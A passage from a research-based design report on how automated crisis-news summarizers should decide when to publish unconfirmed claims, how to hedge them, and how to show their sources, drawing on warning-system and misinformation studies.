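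It's impossible to tell early on which of these events a new crisis will resemble, but a summarizer can check whether anyone in a position to confirm the claim has had the chance. If police hold a briefing on a shooting and take questions about a second gunman without confirming one, that counts against the claim. An hour without news from a village that has lost its phone network isn't evidence against a claim about the village, because people there may have had no way to confirm it.

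### Readers who come early

People mostly share rumors before anyone has resolved them. In the five crises, posts about still-unverified rumors drew between 55 percent (Ottawa) and 96 percent (Charlie Hebdo) of the rumor retweets that Zubiaga and colleagues counted. Interest in an early post fades in less than 20 minutes, so a summarizer that waits two hours will miss many of the people who wanted to know, and they will have read the rumor without its summary.

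A 20-minute wait reaches more of them, but if no answer arrives in that time, the chance that a rumor is true falls only from 70 to 68 percent. A short wait is useful only if the program uses it to check the claim, for example by tracing copies, opening cited articles and reading sensors.

The program's wait adds to other delays. *Quantitative evaluations of earthquake early warning performance* (Saunders and Wald, 2025) compares the times at which ShakeAlert, the US earthquake warning system, published alerts with what people reported afterward. Many had received less warning than the publication times implied, or none. People who do receive a warning also tend to look for confirmation before they act, which researchers call "milling". *A new dataset on milling time and public perception* describes a survey on milling that French researchers conducted after a test tsunami alert on the Mediterranean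 coast in January 2024. A wait that seems short in the program's log can use up much of the time people have to get to high ground.

### What warning systems gain and lose by waiting

Designers of earthquake warnings face a similar choice with better data. Instruments near the source detect an earthquake seconds before strong shaking reaches places farther away. According to USGS's *Earthquake Alerts* (2018), designers can send alerts for weak shaking, which gives people more time to act but causes many unnecessary alerts, or wait until they expect damaging shaking, which leaves less time.

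Minson, Baltay and colleagues (2019), in *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy*, calculated how well such a system could possibly work. They simulated 10 million earthquakes and gave an imaginary system instant, perfect knowledge of each one's size and location. The system still made mistakes, because the shaking at any one place typically differs from the best estimate by a factor of about two. These are the results for a user who suffers damage only in very strong shaking:

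| Probability of damaging shaking needed for an alert | Damaging earthquakes that trigger an alert | Alerts that prove false |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73% | 70% |
| 50% | 28% | 31% |
| 90% | 2% | 6% |

Demanding near-certainty removes most false alerts and nearly all of the useful ones. To find the best threshold for each user, Minson and colleagues worked out how much of the preventable cost of earthquakes the alerts would save:

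saving = [1 − (f + 1)/r] / (m + 1)

Here r is the cost of the damage divided by the cost of the protective action, f is the number of false alerts per correct alert, and m is the number of missed earthquakes per correct alert. Suppose r is 100, as it might be for someone who only has to get under a desk. With a 50 percent threshold, m is about 2.6 and f is about 0.45, so the alerts save 28 percent. With a 5 percent threshold, they save 80 percent, even though 79 percent of the alerts are false.

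A tsunami report on a coast where people can walk uphill in ten minutes is similar, because waiting for a second source could do far more harm than an unnecessary walk. The formula fits other claims badly. When a summary names the wrong suspect, the reader has no protective action to take, and someone else is harmed. Evacuating a hospital can kill patients, which makes r much smaller.

People can also hurt themselves by hurrying to shelter. *The urgency-necessity earthquake alert trade-off* estimated this harm for Israel's earthquake warning system, using records of people injured indirectly during missile attacks. It found that early, uncertain alerts would cause much less harm from injuries than later, more certain ones. Israelis surveyed after the February 2023 earthquakes in Türkiye also preferred the early alerts.

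### Whether false alarms make people stop listening

The formula counts the action a false alert prompts as its only harm. If false alerts also make people more likely to ignore later alerts, the case for waiting is stronger. The best evidence on this effect is mixed. It comes from US tornado warnings, about three-quarters of which are false alarms.

Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, interviewed people within a month of a tornado warning in their area. People were less likely to have taken shelter in counties where a higher share of warnings were false alarms. In most areas, more than half of the warnings were false, yet about 65 percent of respondents rated false alarms in their area as very rare (1 or 2 on a scale of 10). It is unclear how false alarms could affect people's behavior without people noticing how common they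 were, and Trainor and colleagues urged caution about their result.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States and found no link between a county's false alarms and whether people took protective action. This may be partly because the counties were so alike. On average, 87 or 88 percent of their warnings had been false, so few respondents lived anywhere with accurate warnings.

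By contrast, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, whose work includes *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found more deaths and injuries in regions with more false alarms. Trainor and colleagues put the increase at 29 to 40 percent. Casualties are an indirect measure, since those regions may differ in other ways that the statistics don't account for.

US forecasters have since changed their practice. After a tornado devastated Joplin, Missouri, in 2011, the National Weather Service concluded that frequent sirens had left many residents complacent, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. Lim and colleagues report that the share of false alarms has fallen since 2012, but forecasters now miss more tornadoes and give shorter notice.

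A single false alarm seems to do less damage than repeated ones. On 26 October 2024, Israel's earthquake system mistook a planned military explosion for a magnitude 5.2 earthquake and alerted more than a million people. Yagoda-Biran, Nof and Zwebner (2026), in *Monitoring public reaction to an unnecessary earthquake early warning alert*, surveyed 1,043 people shortly afterward. Most were still willing to follow earthquake alerts, though they were less tolerant of false earthquake alerts than of false missile alerts. But after repeated false sirens in Carnation, Washington, a resident told Nautilus that she would now wait to find out whether a siren was real.

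These studies concern official warnings, which people have some reason to trust and no easy way to replace. A summarizer run by a social network may lose its readers' trust sooner. UCL Warning Research Centre (2023) advises agencies to be open about false alarms, because this can reduce skepticism and build trust.

### Thirty-eight minutes in Hawaii

How long a system should wait also depends on how fast it can take a claim back. On 13 January 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency management agency mistook a drill for a real attack. At 8:07 am, the employee sent an alert to phones and television stations across the state, warning that a ballistic missile was on its way and that this was not a drill.

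The agency told the governor at 8:09 that the alert was false, according to MPR News (2018). It posted a correction on Twitter and Facebook at 8:20. The governor did not share it until 8:24 because, he said, he did not know his Twitter password. The agency did not send a correction through the alert system until 8:45, 38 minutes after the false alert. The Journal reported that the state had no standard way to send one. Meanwhile, so many people called 911 that many calls did not connect, according to NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert*.

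A very short wait might have prevented the false alert. The agency did not require a second officer to confirm a missile alert before it went out, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error*. Confirmation would have delayed a real alert by seconds. But it would have stopped the false one only if the second officer had understood that the exercise was a drill, because two people who misunderstand the same message are not independent sources.

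A summarizer that can send a correction within a minute to everyone who saw a claim can reasonably report the claim earlier than one that would need 38 minutes. If readers leave after seeing a headline, the summarizer may have no way to reach them, and it should wait longer before reporting anything that could cause a panic.

### Programs that decide when to stop waiting

Researchers in early rumor detection try to automate the decision. Their programs process the posts about a claim in order and classify the claim as a rumor or not, using as few posts as possible.

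Papers on early versions mostly reported accuracy at fixed times. The best method in *A Gradient Tree Boosting based Approach to Rumor Detecting on Sina Weibo* (2018) was 89.1 percent accurate on the Chinese network Weibo with no waiting and 93.1 percent accurate after 24 hours. A neural network in the same test improved much more, from 77.1 to 91.2 percent. On Twitter threads about breaking news, accuracy rose for about four hours and then leveled off, according to *Rumour detection using graph neural network and oversampling in benchmark Twitter dataset* (2022).

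*CED* (2018) used a probability threshold instead of a fixed waiting time. Its program kept reading reposts until the probability it gave its own answer passed the threshold, set at 0.875 or 0.975. But a program can pass such a threshold early and change its answer later. A successor called HEARD therefore waited until it predicted that its answer would no longer change, which could delay the answer when noisy posts kept arriving. Computing time can also cause delays. Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Rumours with Latency Guarantees using Massive Streaming Data*, proposed discarding some posts under heavy load, on the grounds that catching most rumors quickly is better than catching all of them late.

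In *LLM-based Few-Shot Early Rumor Detection with Imitation Agent*, Zeng, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained a small program to choose when a language model should give its answer. They recorded the model's answer after each post in 50 labeled examples. The program then learned to imitate two kinds of stopping point, the first correct answer and the first correct answer that never changed afterward. It also learned to avoid points where the model settled on a wrong answer.

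Zeng and colleagues scored the results with macro-F1, which averages performance on rumors and non-rumors and has a maximum of 1. On breaking-news threads, a version of ChatGPT scored 0.604 from the first post alone and 0.646 when the small program chose when to stop waiting, after about a fifth of the posts. On claims from a fact-checking site, the score rose from 0.535 to 0.702 after about half of the posts. The program's accuracy fell when they trained it to stop earlier.

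The advantage disappeared on an unfamiliar event. A program trained on the breaking-news threads stopped after 2 percent of the posts about COVID-19 and scored 0.521, while ChatGPT had scored 0.578 from the first post alone. Every crisis is new in this sense, so a designer should not assume that a stopping rule learned from old disasters will work on the next one. The ChatGPT model was GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and a current one might well score higher. But even a better model has little to work with when only one post exists. *RumorGuard* (2026) found that all the systems it tested were relatively inaccurate at that point and improved as comments arrived. Some got slightly worse again after 12 hours, probably because later comments added noise.

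None of these scores measures how well a summarizer could tell true claims from false ones in the first minutes. A program with a perfect score would recognize that a claim was unverified, which a summarizer often knows already. Kochkina and colleagues counted 1,067 true rumors and 638 false ones in the breaking-news data, so a summarizer that dropped every rumor would lose more true claims than false ones. Earliness is usually measured as the share of all posts that the program read, which is awkward for a live system because nobody knows the total in advance. A fifth of the posts could also take anywhere from five minutes to five hours to arrive.

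### Search results that change quickly

Google has used a simpler approach since June 2021, when it introduced a notice for fast-changing topics (Android Police, 2021). The notice begins, "It looks like these results are changing quickly," and explains that reliable sources can take time to add information. Google shows it, with no fixed time limit, when its systems detect that a topic is developing rapidly and that a range of sources hasn't yet covered it.

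Google asks readers to wait but still shows the search results below its notice. Google's *Helping you evaluate information online* recommends checking back later or trying another search. Readers can look through the links and see who published each one. An AI summary above the links gives them a finished answer instead, so the same notice would probably protect them less.

Google announced the notice for ordinary search results, before it put AI summaries above them. Much less is publicly known about when search engines hold back AI answers on breaking news. A summarizer could use a similar trigger to delay its text and show a few links with dates instead. Telling someone on a beach after an earthquake to check back later is dangerous, so the page should still show any official safety instructions while the rest of the summary is delayed.

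## Wording a claim as uncertain

A summarizer that reports a claim before anyone has confirmed it needs to tell readers that the claim may be wrong. In the bridge example, the system at 6:10 pm has the driver's photograph and the resident's account, and it puts the chance of a collapse at 80 percent. It could hedge the claim in five ways:

| Kind of hedge | The bridge claim |
|---|---|
| Doubt about the claim | Unconfirmed: the Mill Road bridge has collapsed. |
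| Attribution | A driver and a resident say the Mill Road bridge has collapsed. |
| Stated probability | There is about an 80 percent chance that the Mill Road bridge has collapsed. |
| Statement of what is unknown | The highway agency has not said whether the Mill Road bridge is standing. |
| Blanket disclaimer | The Mill Road bridge has collapsed. This summary can make mistakes. |

The word "unconfirmed" expresses doubt but not how much, since it fits a claim that is 20 percent likely to be true as well as one that is 80 percent likely. Attribution gives readers evidence they can judge for themselves, while a probability gives them only the system's judgment. A statement of what is unknown points to someone who could settle the matter, but by itself it doesn't explain why anyone thinks the bridge has fallen. A disclaimer, like the one under X's Grok stories, casts the same doubt on everything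 on the page.

Naming the sources and saying what is unconfirmed often works better than using either hedge alone. "A driver and a resident say the Mill Road bridge has collapsed; the highway agency has not said whether it is standing" gives readers both the evidence and its limits. The vaguer "reports say" would hide that the 5,000 posts came from two people, which is the most useful fact about them.

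### How people hedged in Boston and Sydney

People who post about a crisis also hedge, and a summarizer has to interpret their hedges before it writes its own. In *Could This Be True?*, Starbird, Spiro and colleagues coded posts about three rumors from the Boston bombing and three from the Sydney café siege, and sorted expressions of doubt into two broad groups, shields and milling.

Shields protect the writer if the claim proves false. An attribution shield passes responsibility to a source, which the writer may name ("police said"), leave unnamed ("reports say") or imply ("apparently"). A plausibility shield expresses either the writer's own doubt ("I think") or doubt about the situation ("possibly", "unconfirmed"). Milling is talk in which people work out together what has happened. They propose theories, challenge them, ask questions, criticize a source, say that nobody knows anything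 yet, or express disbelief, hope or fear. One post can do several of these things.

| Rumor | Outcome | Posts | Denied it | Expressed doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man had planned to propose to a woman hurt or killed at the marathon | False | 3,146 | 16% | 2% |
| US government agents carried out the bombing | False | 3,568 | 4% | 43% |
| Sunil Tripathi was one of the bombers | False | 27,934 | 16% | 12% |
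| A hostage had phoned the radio host Ray Hadley | True | 2,679 | 1% | 23% |
| Police were raiding homes in Lakemba | False | 1,338 | 61% | 11% |
| The Sydney gunman was wearing an explosive device | False | 2,583 | 3% | 23% |

The amount of doubt people expressed did not distinguish the true rumor from the false ones. People doubted the true story about Hadley exactly as often as the false one about explosives, probably because Hadley had a reputation for spreading rumors. They hardly doubted the rumor about a marriage proposal. Six hand-picked rumors are too few to establish a general rate, but enough to show that a program can't treat hedged posts as probably false.

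Doubt was more useful as an early sign that a claim was unverified, because it usually appeared before denials. Before the false scanner report, for example, most posts about Tripathi were speculative, but only 18 of 780 were denials. A summarizer could therefore start checking a claim when people begin to hedge it, rather than wait for a denial.

People also stopped hedging when they had no good reason to stop. After the scanner report, only 13 percent of posts about Tripathi expressed doubt. Attributing a claim to a source that readers trust, such as the police, can therefore lead them to take it as confirmed instead of uncertain.

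The explosives rumor changed in a similar way. During its first hour, 61 percent of posts expressed doubt, many of them from news accounts using phrases such as "likely a bomb". In a later wave, only 38 of 378 posts (10 percent) did. If a summarizer had copied the tone of recent posts, its wording would have become more confident too. A summarizer should instead base its wording on the support level it has assigned to the claim, which rises only when new evidence arrives.

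About a third of the doubtful posts, 2,148 in total, asked leading questions. One named Tripathi and asked whether he was one of the marathon bombing suspects. Starbird and colleagues suspect that people phrase claims this way partly because they have doubts and partly to avoid blame if the claim proves false.

### What readers take from a question or a label

Most experiments on how readers respond to hedges have used ordinary news or statistics, and none of those described here used crisis news. They can suggest which wording is likely to mislead, but not how strongly it will affect a frightened person who must decide quickly what to do.

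Wording an accusation as a question can still harm the reputation of the person it names. In 1981, the psychologist Daniel Wegner and colleagues published experiments on innuendo, including headlines that only asked whether someone had done something wrong. The innuendo was less persuasive than a direct accusation but still gave readers a worse impression of the person, even when the source had little credibility.

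Swann, Giuliano and Wegner (1982) proposed in *Where Leading Questions Can Lead* that people treat a leading question as evidence because they expect the person asking it to have a reason. A headline such as "Is missing student the Boston bomber?" therefore suggests that a newsroom or a program has found evidence that points to him.

An implied claim may also be harder to correct than a stated one. *The continued influence of implied and explicitly stated misinformation in news reports* found that a correction worked much less well when a report had only implied the false claim. Pacific Standard's *The Unique Danger of Implied Misinformation* describes a test in which some people read that a man was a suspect and others read a version that only hinted at his guilt. The second group held on to the idea more firmly after the correction. A summary that says "Police are questioning a man who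 lived near the school" could have the same effect, even if every word is true.

Question headlines also inform people poorly. *Exaggerated and Questioning Clickbait Headlines and Their Influence on Media Learning* reports an experiment in which 629 US adults saw an accurate, exaggerated or questioning headline about white wine and skin cancer, either alone or with the article. They then answered three questions testing whether they could apply what they had read. Those who saw the questioning headline got about 0.2 fewer answers right, on average, than either other group. The difference from the accurate-headline group narrowly missed statistical significance.

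Among people who read the whole article, those who had seen one of the two clickbait headlines recognized fewer of its facts than those who had seen the accurate one, though they understood it about as well. A second experiment with 1,674 people covered three other news topics, and the researchers concluded that correct information in the article was probably not enough to overcome a misleading headline.

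*The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2014) found that people were less likely to remember an article's key facts when its headline emphasized a secondary point. A summary that states a rumor in its headline and expresses doubt only in its third sentence is likely to do worse, because many people won't read that far.

Readers may dislike questions as well. In January 2016, the Engaging News Project showed 2,057 US adults different styles of political headline, and they reacted more negatively to questions than to traditional headlines, according to *Readers perceive question-based headlines more negatively, study shows*. One of the questions asked how "kooky" a proposal by Donald Trump was, so some readers may have disliked the mocking tone more than the question format.

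Labels such as "unverified" and "disputed" create another problem, because readers may assume that items without a label are more likely to be accurate. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues called this the implied truth effect. In their 2020 experiments, warnings on some false political headlines reduced belief in those headlines but made the unlabeled false ones seem more accurate. When the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified, the effect disappeared.

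Those warnings labeled stories as disputed by fact-checkers, which is much stronger than "unverified", so the effect could be smaller in crisis summaries. But if a summary labels two of its six claims as unconfirmed, readers have good reason to assume that someone has confirmed the other four. The designer therefore has to either leave only confirmed claims unlabeled or label both groups.

A summarizer should also distinguish "unverified" from "disputed." Calling the bridge collapse disputed before anyone has denied it would falsely imply that someone has.

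### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Publishers may avoid hedging because they fear it makes them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people and one on the BBC News website. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global temperature. One group saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Another also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. The third read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

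The table shows the combined effects from the four online experiments, relative to giving the estimate alone. Effects are measured in *d*, the difference between two groups' average answers divided by how widely individual answers vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 is a large one.

| Effect on | Numerical range | Verbal statement |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
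| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

A hedge is meant to warn people not to rely too much on a number, so some loss of trust in the number is desirable. Losing trust in the source is what harms a publisher, and that loss was small when the uncertainty was stated in words and negligible when it was given as a range. The result also held for migration, which divides the British public. People's views on immigration affected how much they trusted the figures but not how they reacted to the uncertainty.

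In the BBC experiment in October 2019, 1,531 participants saw a live story that gave the unemployment rate as 3.9 percent, as "an estimated 3.9%", or as an estimate with a range from 3.7 to 4.1 percent. The range made the figure seem slightly more uncertain (*d* = 0.19) but had no measurable effect on trust in the figure or the statisticians.

The verbal statement's vagueness may have caused some of the distrust. Unlike the range, it did not tell people how far off the estimate might be, so we can't simply conclude that numbers are better than words. Statisticians also have a reputation that a social network's summarizer lacks, and an official unemployment rate is less doubtful than the first posts after an explosion.

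The experiments provide more convincing evidence about wording that fails to convey uncertainty. Adding "estimated" or "around" did not make people see a figure as more uncertain. Replacing "somewhat" in "somewhat higher or lower" with "slightly" or "a lot" made no clear difference either. Earlier research reviewed by van der Bles and colleagues also found that people differ considerably in how they interpret words such as "likely". A designer who relies on one such word may therefore fail to warn some readers.

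A summarizer can express uncertainty about a quantity as a range, as in "between 12 and 20 people have died, according to two hospitals". A yes-or-no claim, such as "the bridge has collapsed", has no range, but the summarizer can write "probably (about 80 percent)" if its probabilities are calibrated. The number limits how differently readers can interpret "probably". If nobody has checked the calibration, the number would look more precise than it is, and describing the evidence would be more honest.

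### How hedges disappear in machine summaries

A summarizer's language model may remove careful wording even when its instructions call for it. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models rewrite single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. Another model then judged which version of each sentence sounded more certain, without being told which was the original.

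When the models rewrote 397 scientific findings as news, they changed the level of certainty in 44 to 75 percent of them. Across the tests, most models made a sentence more certain 1.5 to 2 times as often as they made it less certain. In one example, a radiologist listed a lung disease as a possible explanation for something on an X-ray, and the model paraphrased the sentence to say the disease was the explanation.

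The exact percentages are imprecise because judgments of certainty are subjective. The 129 people who checked a sample of the pairs agreed only weakly with each other. But the judging model's answers were closer to their average than a typical person's were, so the general pattern is probably right.

Using a larger model did not always help. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 56 percent of the news sentences, compared with 75 percent for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, but GPT-5.4 did no better than its smallest version. The two models with the highest rates wrote in the style of science journalism, with phrases such as "Scientists have" and verbs such as "discovered". Journalists' sentences about the same findings differed in certainty from the originals only 24 percent of the time, though the journalists were not doing quite the same task.

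The models distorted radiology reports less, changing 13 to 38 percent of sentences. Belem and colleagues suggest that a model's training data may include claims similar to a scientific finding, but contains nothing about a particular patient. A report about a particular bridge is similar to a radiology report in this respect. But crisis summarizers usually write in the style of news, which the models distorted most often.

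Live summaries carry an extra risk because the program keeps rewriting them, and each rewrite can make uncertain claims sound more certain. In the radiology test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20 percent of the sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40 percent after five. A summary that updates every five minutes would reach its fifth rewrite in under half an hour. To prevent these errors from building up, the program should write each update from its stored claims and evidence, never from its previous text.

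Telling the model to be careful helps only partly. Instructions to preserve meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original certainty reduced changes in certainty in news rewrites from 64 to 42 percent. The remaining errors overstated and understated certainty about equally often. They would largely cancel out in an average, but a reader who sees an overstated claim isn't helped by an understated one elsewhere.

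In an earlier test, asking for accuracy made overly broad conclusions more common. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 machine summaries with the scientific texts they were based on. A conclusion was too broad if, for example, it said a treatment helps patients in general when the text said only that it helped the patients in one trial. Machine summaries were nearly five times as likely as expert-written ones to contain such conclusions.

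Broad conclusions were 45 percentage points more common in ChatGPT-4o's summaries of medical abstracts than in the abstracts themselves when the prompt simply asked for a summary, and 60 points more common when the prompt told it to avoid inaccuracies. Claude models showed no significant tendency to overgeneralize. In a crisis, overgeneralizing would turn "some homes on Mill Road have flooded" into "homes on Mill Road have flooded".

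The two studies had different results for temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Peters and Chin-Yee found far fewer broad conclusions at the lowest setting, while Belem and colleagues found more distortion of certainty. They tested different models and measured different errors, so a designer has to test this setting on the model and kind of text the summarizer will use.

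Models drop attributions as well as words of doubt. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, gave ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM up to 300 documents about the US effort to ban TikTok and asked the kinds of questions a reporter might. Of 40 answers, 12 contained at least one unsupported statement. The models rarely invented names or numbers. More often they added interpretations the documents didn't support or presented opinions as facts, for example by stating a senator's view of TikTok's dangers without attributing it to the senator.

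Sometimes the models kept a hedge such as "is seen as" but left out whose view it was. NotebookLM, which cites passages for its answers, made errors in 13 percent of them (2 of 15), compared with 40 percent for each of the other two tools. This suggests that requiring citations helps, but the tools also differed in other ways, and one person did all the coding.

Summarizers may lose informal hedges most easily. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that summaries of Japanese YouTube videos tended to drop conversational hedges, while formal ones became slightly more common. Many people at a disaster hedge informally. A post like "think the bridge is gone?? can't really see from here" contains two warnings that a model could easily remove as clutter. The summarizer should record such doubt when it first extracts the claim.

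### Why the model should not choose the hedge

Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether a model's hedges match its confidence, for example whether it writes "probably" when it is fairly confident and "possibly" when it is not. They used 13 models and 11 sets of questions. They estimated a model's internal confidence in each sentence by having it answer the same question several more times and checking how often the new answers contradicted the sentence. They then averaged these estimates for each hedge, such as "I think" or "perhaps".

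A model could pass this test while using "perhaps" differently from people, as long as it was consistent, but the models still did poorly. Their averages for different hedges were close together, and the average for a given hedge changed from one subject to another. For most models, the order of the hedges looked fairly stable, but much of that stability came from including sentences with no hedge. For Qwen3-32B, the correlation between rankings in different subjects was 0.88 with unhedged sentences included and 0.27 without them. Readers can therefore infer something about a model's confidence from whether it hedges, but little from which hedge it uses.

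Asking the model to state its confidence as a number does not solve this. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90 percent of the time, whether or not they are right. Douglas and colleagues' earthquake system used a model of this size and also gave many scores of 100.

Summarizers may be less likely to explain uncertainty during crises, when people most need to know about it. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites research in which models were less likely to explain probabilities when the situation was more severe or the user sounded anxious, though this might not hold for summaries.

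The program should choose the hedge from a short fixed list of phrases, based on the claim's support level, and leave the model to write the rest of the sentence. The model's own confidence is the wrong basis for the hedge, even when reported accurately, because a model can be highly confident that fifty posts report a second gunman but unable to tell whether there is one. Using fixed phrases also lets the program check automatically that the hedge is still there, which is much easier than judging how certain a sentence sounds.

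### Does a hedge excuse spreading a rumor?

Critics of news coverage argue that hedges let publishers profit from a rumor without being responsible for it. A report summarized by Columbia Journalism Review says news organizations play a powerful role in spreading falsehoods by the way they cover unverified claims. Notes at snurb.info describe a study of about 1,400 news articles from around the 2016 US election, in which phrases such as "whether or not this is true" marked rumors as doubtful but also helped keep them circulating. In Sydney, news accounts that wrote "likely a bomb" helped spread the claim, which others then repeated without "likely".

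This objection is right about accusations and obscure claims, which a summarizer has good reason to withhold. It is weaker when people could use the claim to protect themselves. Drivers approaching Mill Road are better off knowing that two people have reported a bridge collapse, even if the reports turn out to be false.

People and models will both copy hedged claims without the hedge, so a designer can consider the effect of that before publishing one. Without its hedge, a report of a fallen bridge sends some drivers the long way round, while an accusation of murder could get someone killed. Hedging is not enough if the unhedged version would do serious harm that a correction could not undo.

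The opposite complaint is that a summary that hedges every claim is uninformative. If every line begins with "reportedly", readers can't tell a flood recorded by three river gauges from one mentioned by an anonymous account. Constant hedging also means the summarizer can never be shown to be wrong, which benefits its owner more than its readers. The remedy is to state confirmed claims without "reportedly", as in "The river passed its flood level at 5:40 pm, according to the Mill Road gauge."

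Plain statements also make the remaining hedges easier to notice. A page could put claims under two headings, "Confirmed" and "Not confirmed", so readers wouldn't assume that unlabeled claims had passed a check. Within the second group, readers can probably distinguish at most two or three levels of support, because "slightly" and "a lot" made little difference in the experiments.

### Rules for wording

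Summarizers should show in the headline that a claim is unconfirmed, because many people read nothing else and the article may not undo a misleading first impression. The warning should come first, since phones and sidebars cut headlines short. "Mill Road bridge collapses, unconfirmed reports say" may appear as "Mill Road bridge collapses", while "Unconfirmed: two people say Mill Road bridge is down" would keep its warning. If a claim is too complicated to hedge in a headline, the headline should use something confirmed, such as the flood warning, and leave the claim for the text.

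The hedge belongs in the same sentence as the claim, preferably in the main clause, because people quote single sentences and other programs extract them. "The bridge has collapsed. This has not been confirmed" presents the collapse as fact when someone copies only the first sentence. "Nobody has confirmed reports that the bridge has collapsed" is harder to quote without the doubt.

Each hedge should cover one claim. In "police are reportedly investigating after a gunman killed three people", the reader cannot tell whether the doubt concerns the investigation, the gunman or the deaths. Attributing each claim separately makes this clear: "Three people have died, according to the hospital. Witnesses say a gunman shot them; police have not said how they died."

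A hedged claim also needs a timestamp, because "unconfirmed" describes the evidence at one moment. *Where did you get that?* (2025) compared machine summaries of crises with source sentences that a program had matched to them. It found six clear contradictions, mostly because the details came from different times. Adding "as of 6:10 pm" lets readers see that a claim may be out of date, even in a screenshot shared an hour later.

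Finally, the summary should say what would settle the claim and what to do in the meantime. The bridge summary might read: "Unconfirmed: two people say the Mill Road bridge has collapsed, but a sensor there was still counting cars at 6:20 pm. The highway agency can confirm whether it is open. Until it does, use another route." A driver can act on this without working out how likely the collapse is. The program can also store the agency's name with the claim, check for its statement, and replace the hedge as soon as the statement arrives.

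## Showing readers where a claim comes from

A summarizer can hedge a claim to warn readers that it may be wrong, and can also show them the evidence behind it. X attaches related posts to each of its AI stories, but if those posts all copy one caption, a reader would have to open every one to find out. A good provenance display shows readers that the posts share a source.

### What an entry can hold

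An entry can start with the first known post about the claim. This may not be the very first post, because an earlier one may be in a private group or its writer may have deleted it. The entry should give the post's time and say separately where the writer was and where the event happened, because someone posting about a bridge collapse from another country didn't see it happen.

The entry also gives the kind of source: witness, official, news outlet or unknown. Most witnesses on social media are people who call themselves witnesses, so the wording should reflect that until somebody has checked. Next come the number of independent sources, which leaves out copies, and any denials. At 6:21 pm, the full entry for the Mill Road bridge might look like this:

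| Part of the entry | Mill Road bridge, 6:21 pm |
|---|---|
| Claim | The bridge had collapsed by 6:04 pm |
| Status | Unconfirmed; the evidence conflicts |
| First known post | 6:04 pm, from a driver who reports being at the bridge, with a photograph of a broken span |
| Other first-hand posts | 6:09 pm, from a resident who says she watched from her window as it fell |
| Kind of source | Two self-described witnesses, no officials |
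| Independent sources | One or two; nobody has yet asked the resident what she saw |
| Copies | All other posts found, and a local radio story, trace back to these two people |
| Photograph | Nobody has yet matched it to Mill Road |
| Evidence against | A road sensor on the bridge was still counting cars at 6:20 pm |
| Denials | None found |
| Who could settle it | The highway agency, which has not commented |

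The sensor reading has its own row because it isn't a denial from the agency, whose staff may not have looked at it yet. "None found" is more accurate than "none" because the search may have missed a denial.

### DISAANA and its contradicting posts

Japan has had a public system of this kind. After the 2011 earthquake and tsunami, people posted a lot of useful information on Twitter, but those who needed it struggled to find it. In April 2015 the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT), a government research institute, opened a trial service, DISAANA ("disaster-information analyzer"), which analyzed Japanese tweets as they arrived.

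The Japan Times (2015) reported that DISAANA users entered a type of disaster, a location or both, and got a map with pins for posts from the area. Torisawa (2016) explains in *DISAANA and D-SUMM* that they could also ask questions such as "What is in short supply in Tokyo?" When other posts contradicted an answer, DISAANA listed them beside it and left users to compare the two. NICT said it aimed to give people material for judging the quality of information from several angles, which is a more modest aim than telling them what is true.

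To develop and test the system, NICT received a Twitter data grant that gave it access to every Japanese tweet from the month after the 2011 earthquake. Twitter accepted only 6 of more than 1,300 grant proposals in that round. NICT also ran a field trial in Miyazaki, in southern Japan.

DISAANA had its first major test in a real disaster in April 2016, when earthquakes struck Kumamoto. Many people slept in their cars or gathered outside the official shelters, and the authorities did not know what they needed. A team in Japan's Cabinet Secretariat used DISAANA to find out and passed the results to the local disaster headquarters. The official in charge said it was particularly useful right after the earthquake, when local governments were in disarray. This is one user's opinion about finding people's needs, so we can't tell from it whether the contradicting posts helped anyone reject a false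 report.

In October 2016, NICT added D-SUMM, a summarizer that condensed reports about a chosen area so that rescue workers could see the overall situation. In his 2020 slides, *災害時におけるDISAANA、D-SUMMの活用* ("Using DISAANA and D-SUMM in disasters"), Kiyonori Otake, who led the DISAANA project, still listed credibility and confusion from false rumors among the main problems of social media in disasters.

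Listing contradictions works only if someone has contradicted the claim. Hardly anyone denied the false report of looting in Santiago, so readers would have seen almost nothing beside it. A plain list also gives a stranger's denial the same weight as one from police at the scene. Each denial therefore needs the same details about its source as the claim does, including how the person denying it would know.

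### Readers trust links they do not open

Showing a claim's source is of little use if readers don't look at it, and people seem to check AI answers less often than they say. In the Reuters Institute's survey for *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), 33 percent of people who had seen AI answers in search said they always or often clicked the links. Pew Research Center recorded the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked the sources in Google's AI summaries about 1 percent of the time, according to The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*. They clicked ordinary search results in 8 percent of searches with a summary and 15 percent of those without one.

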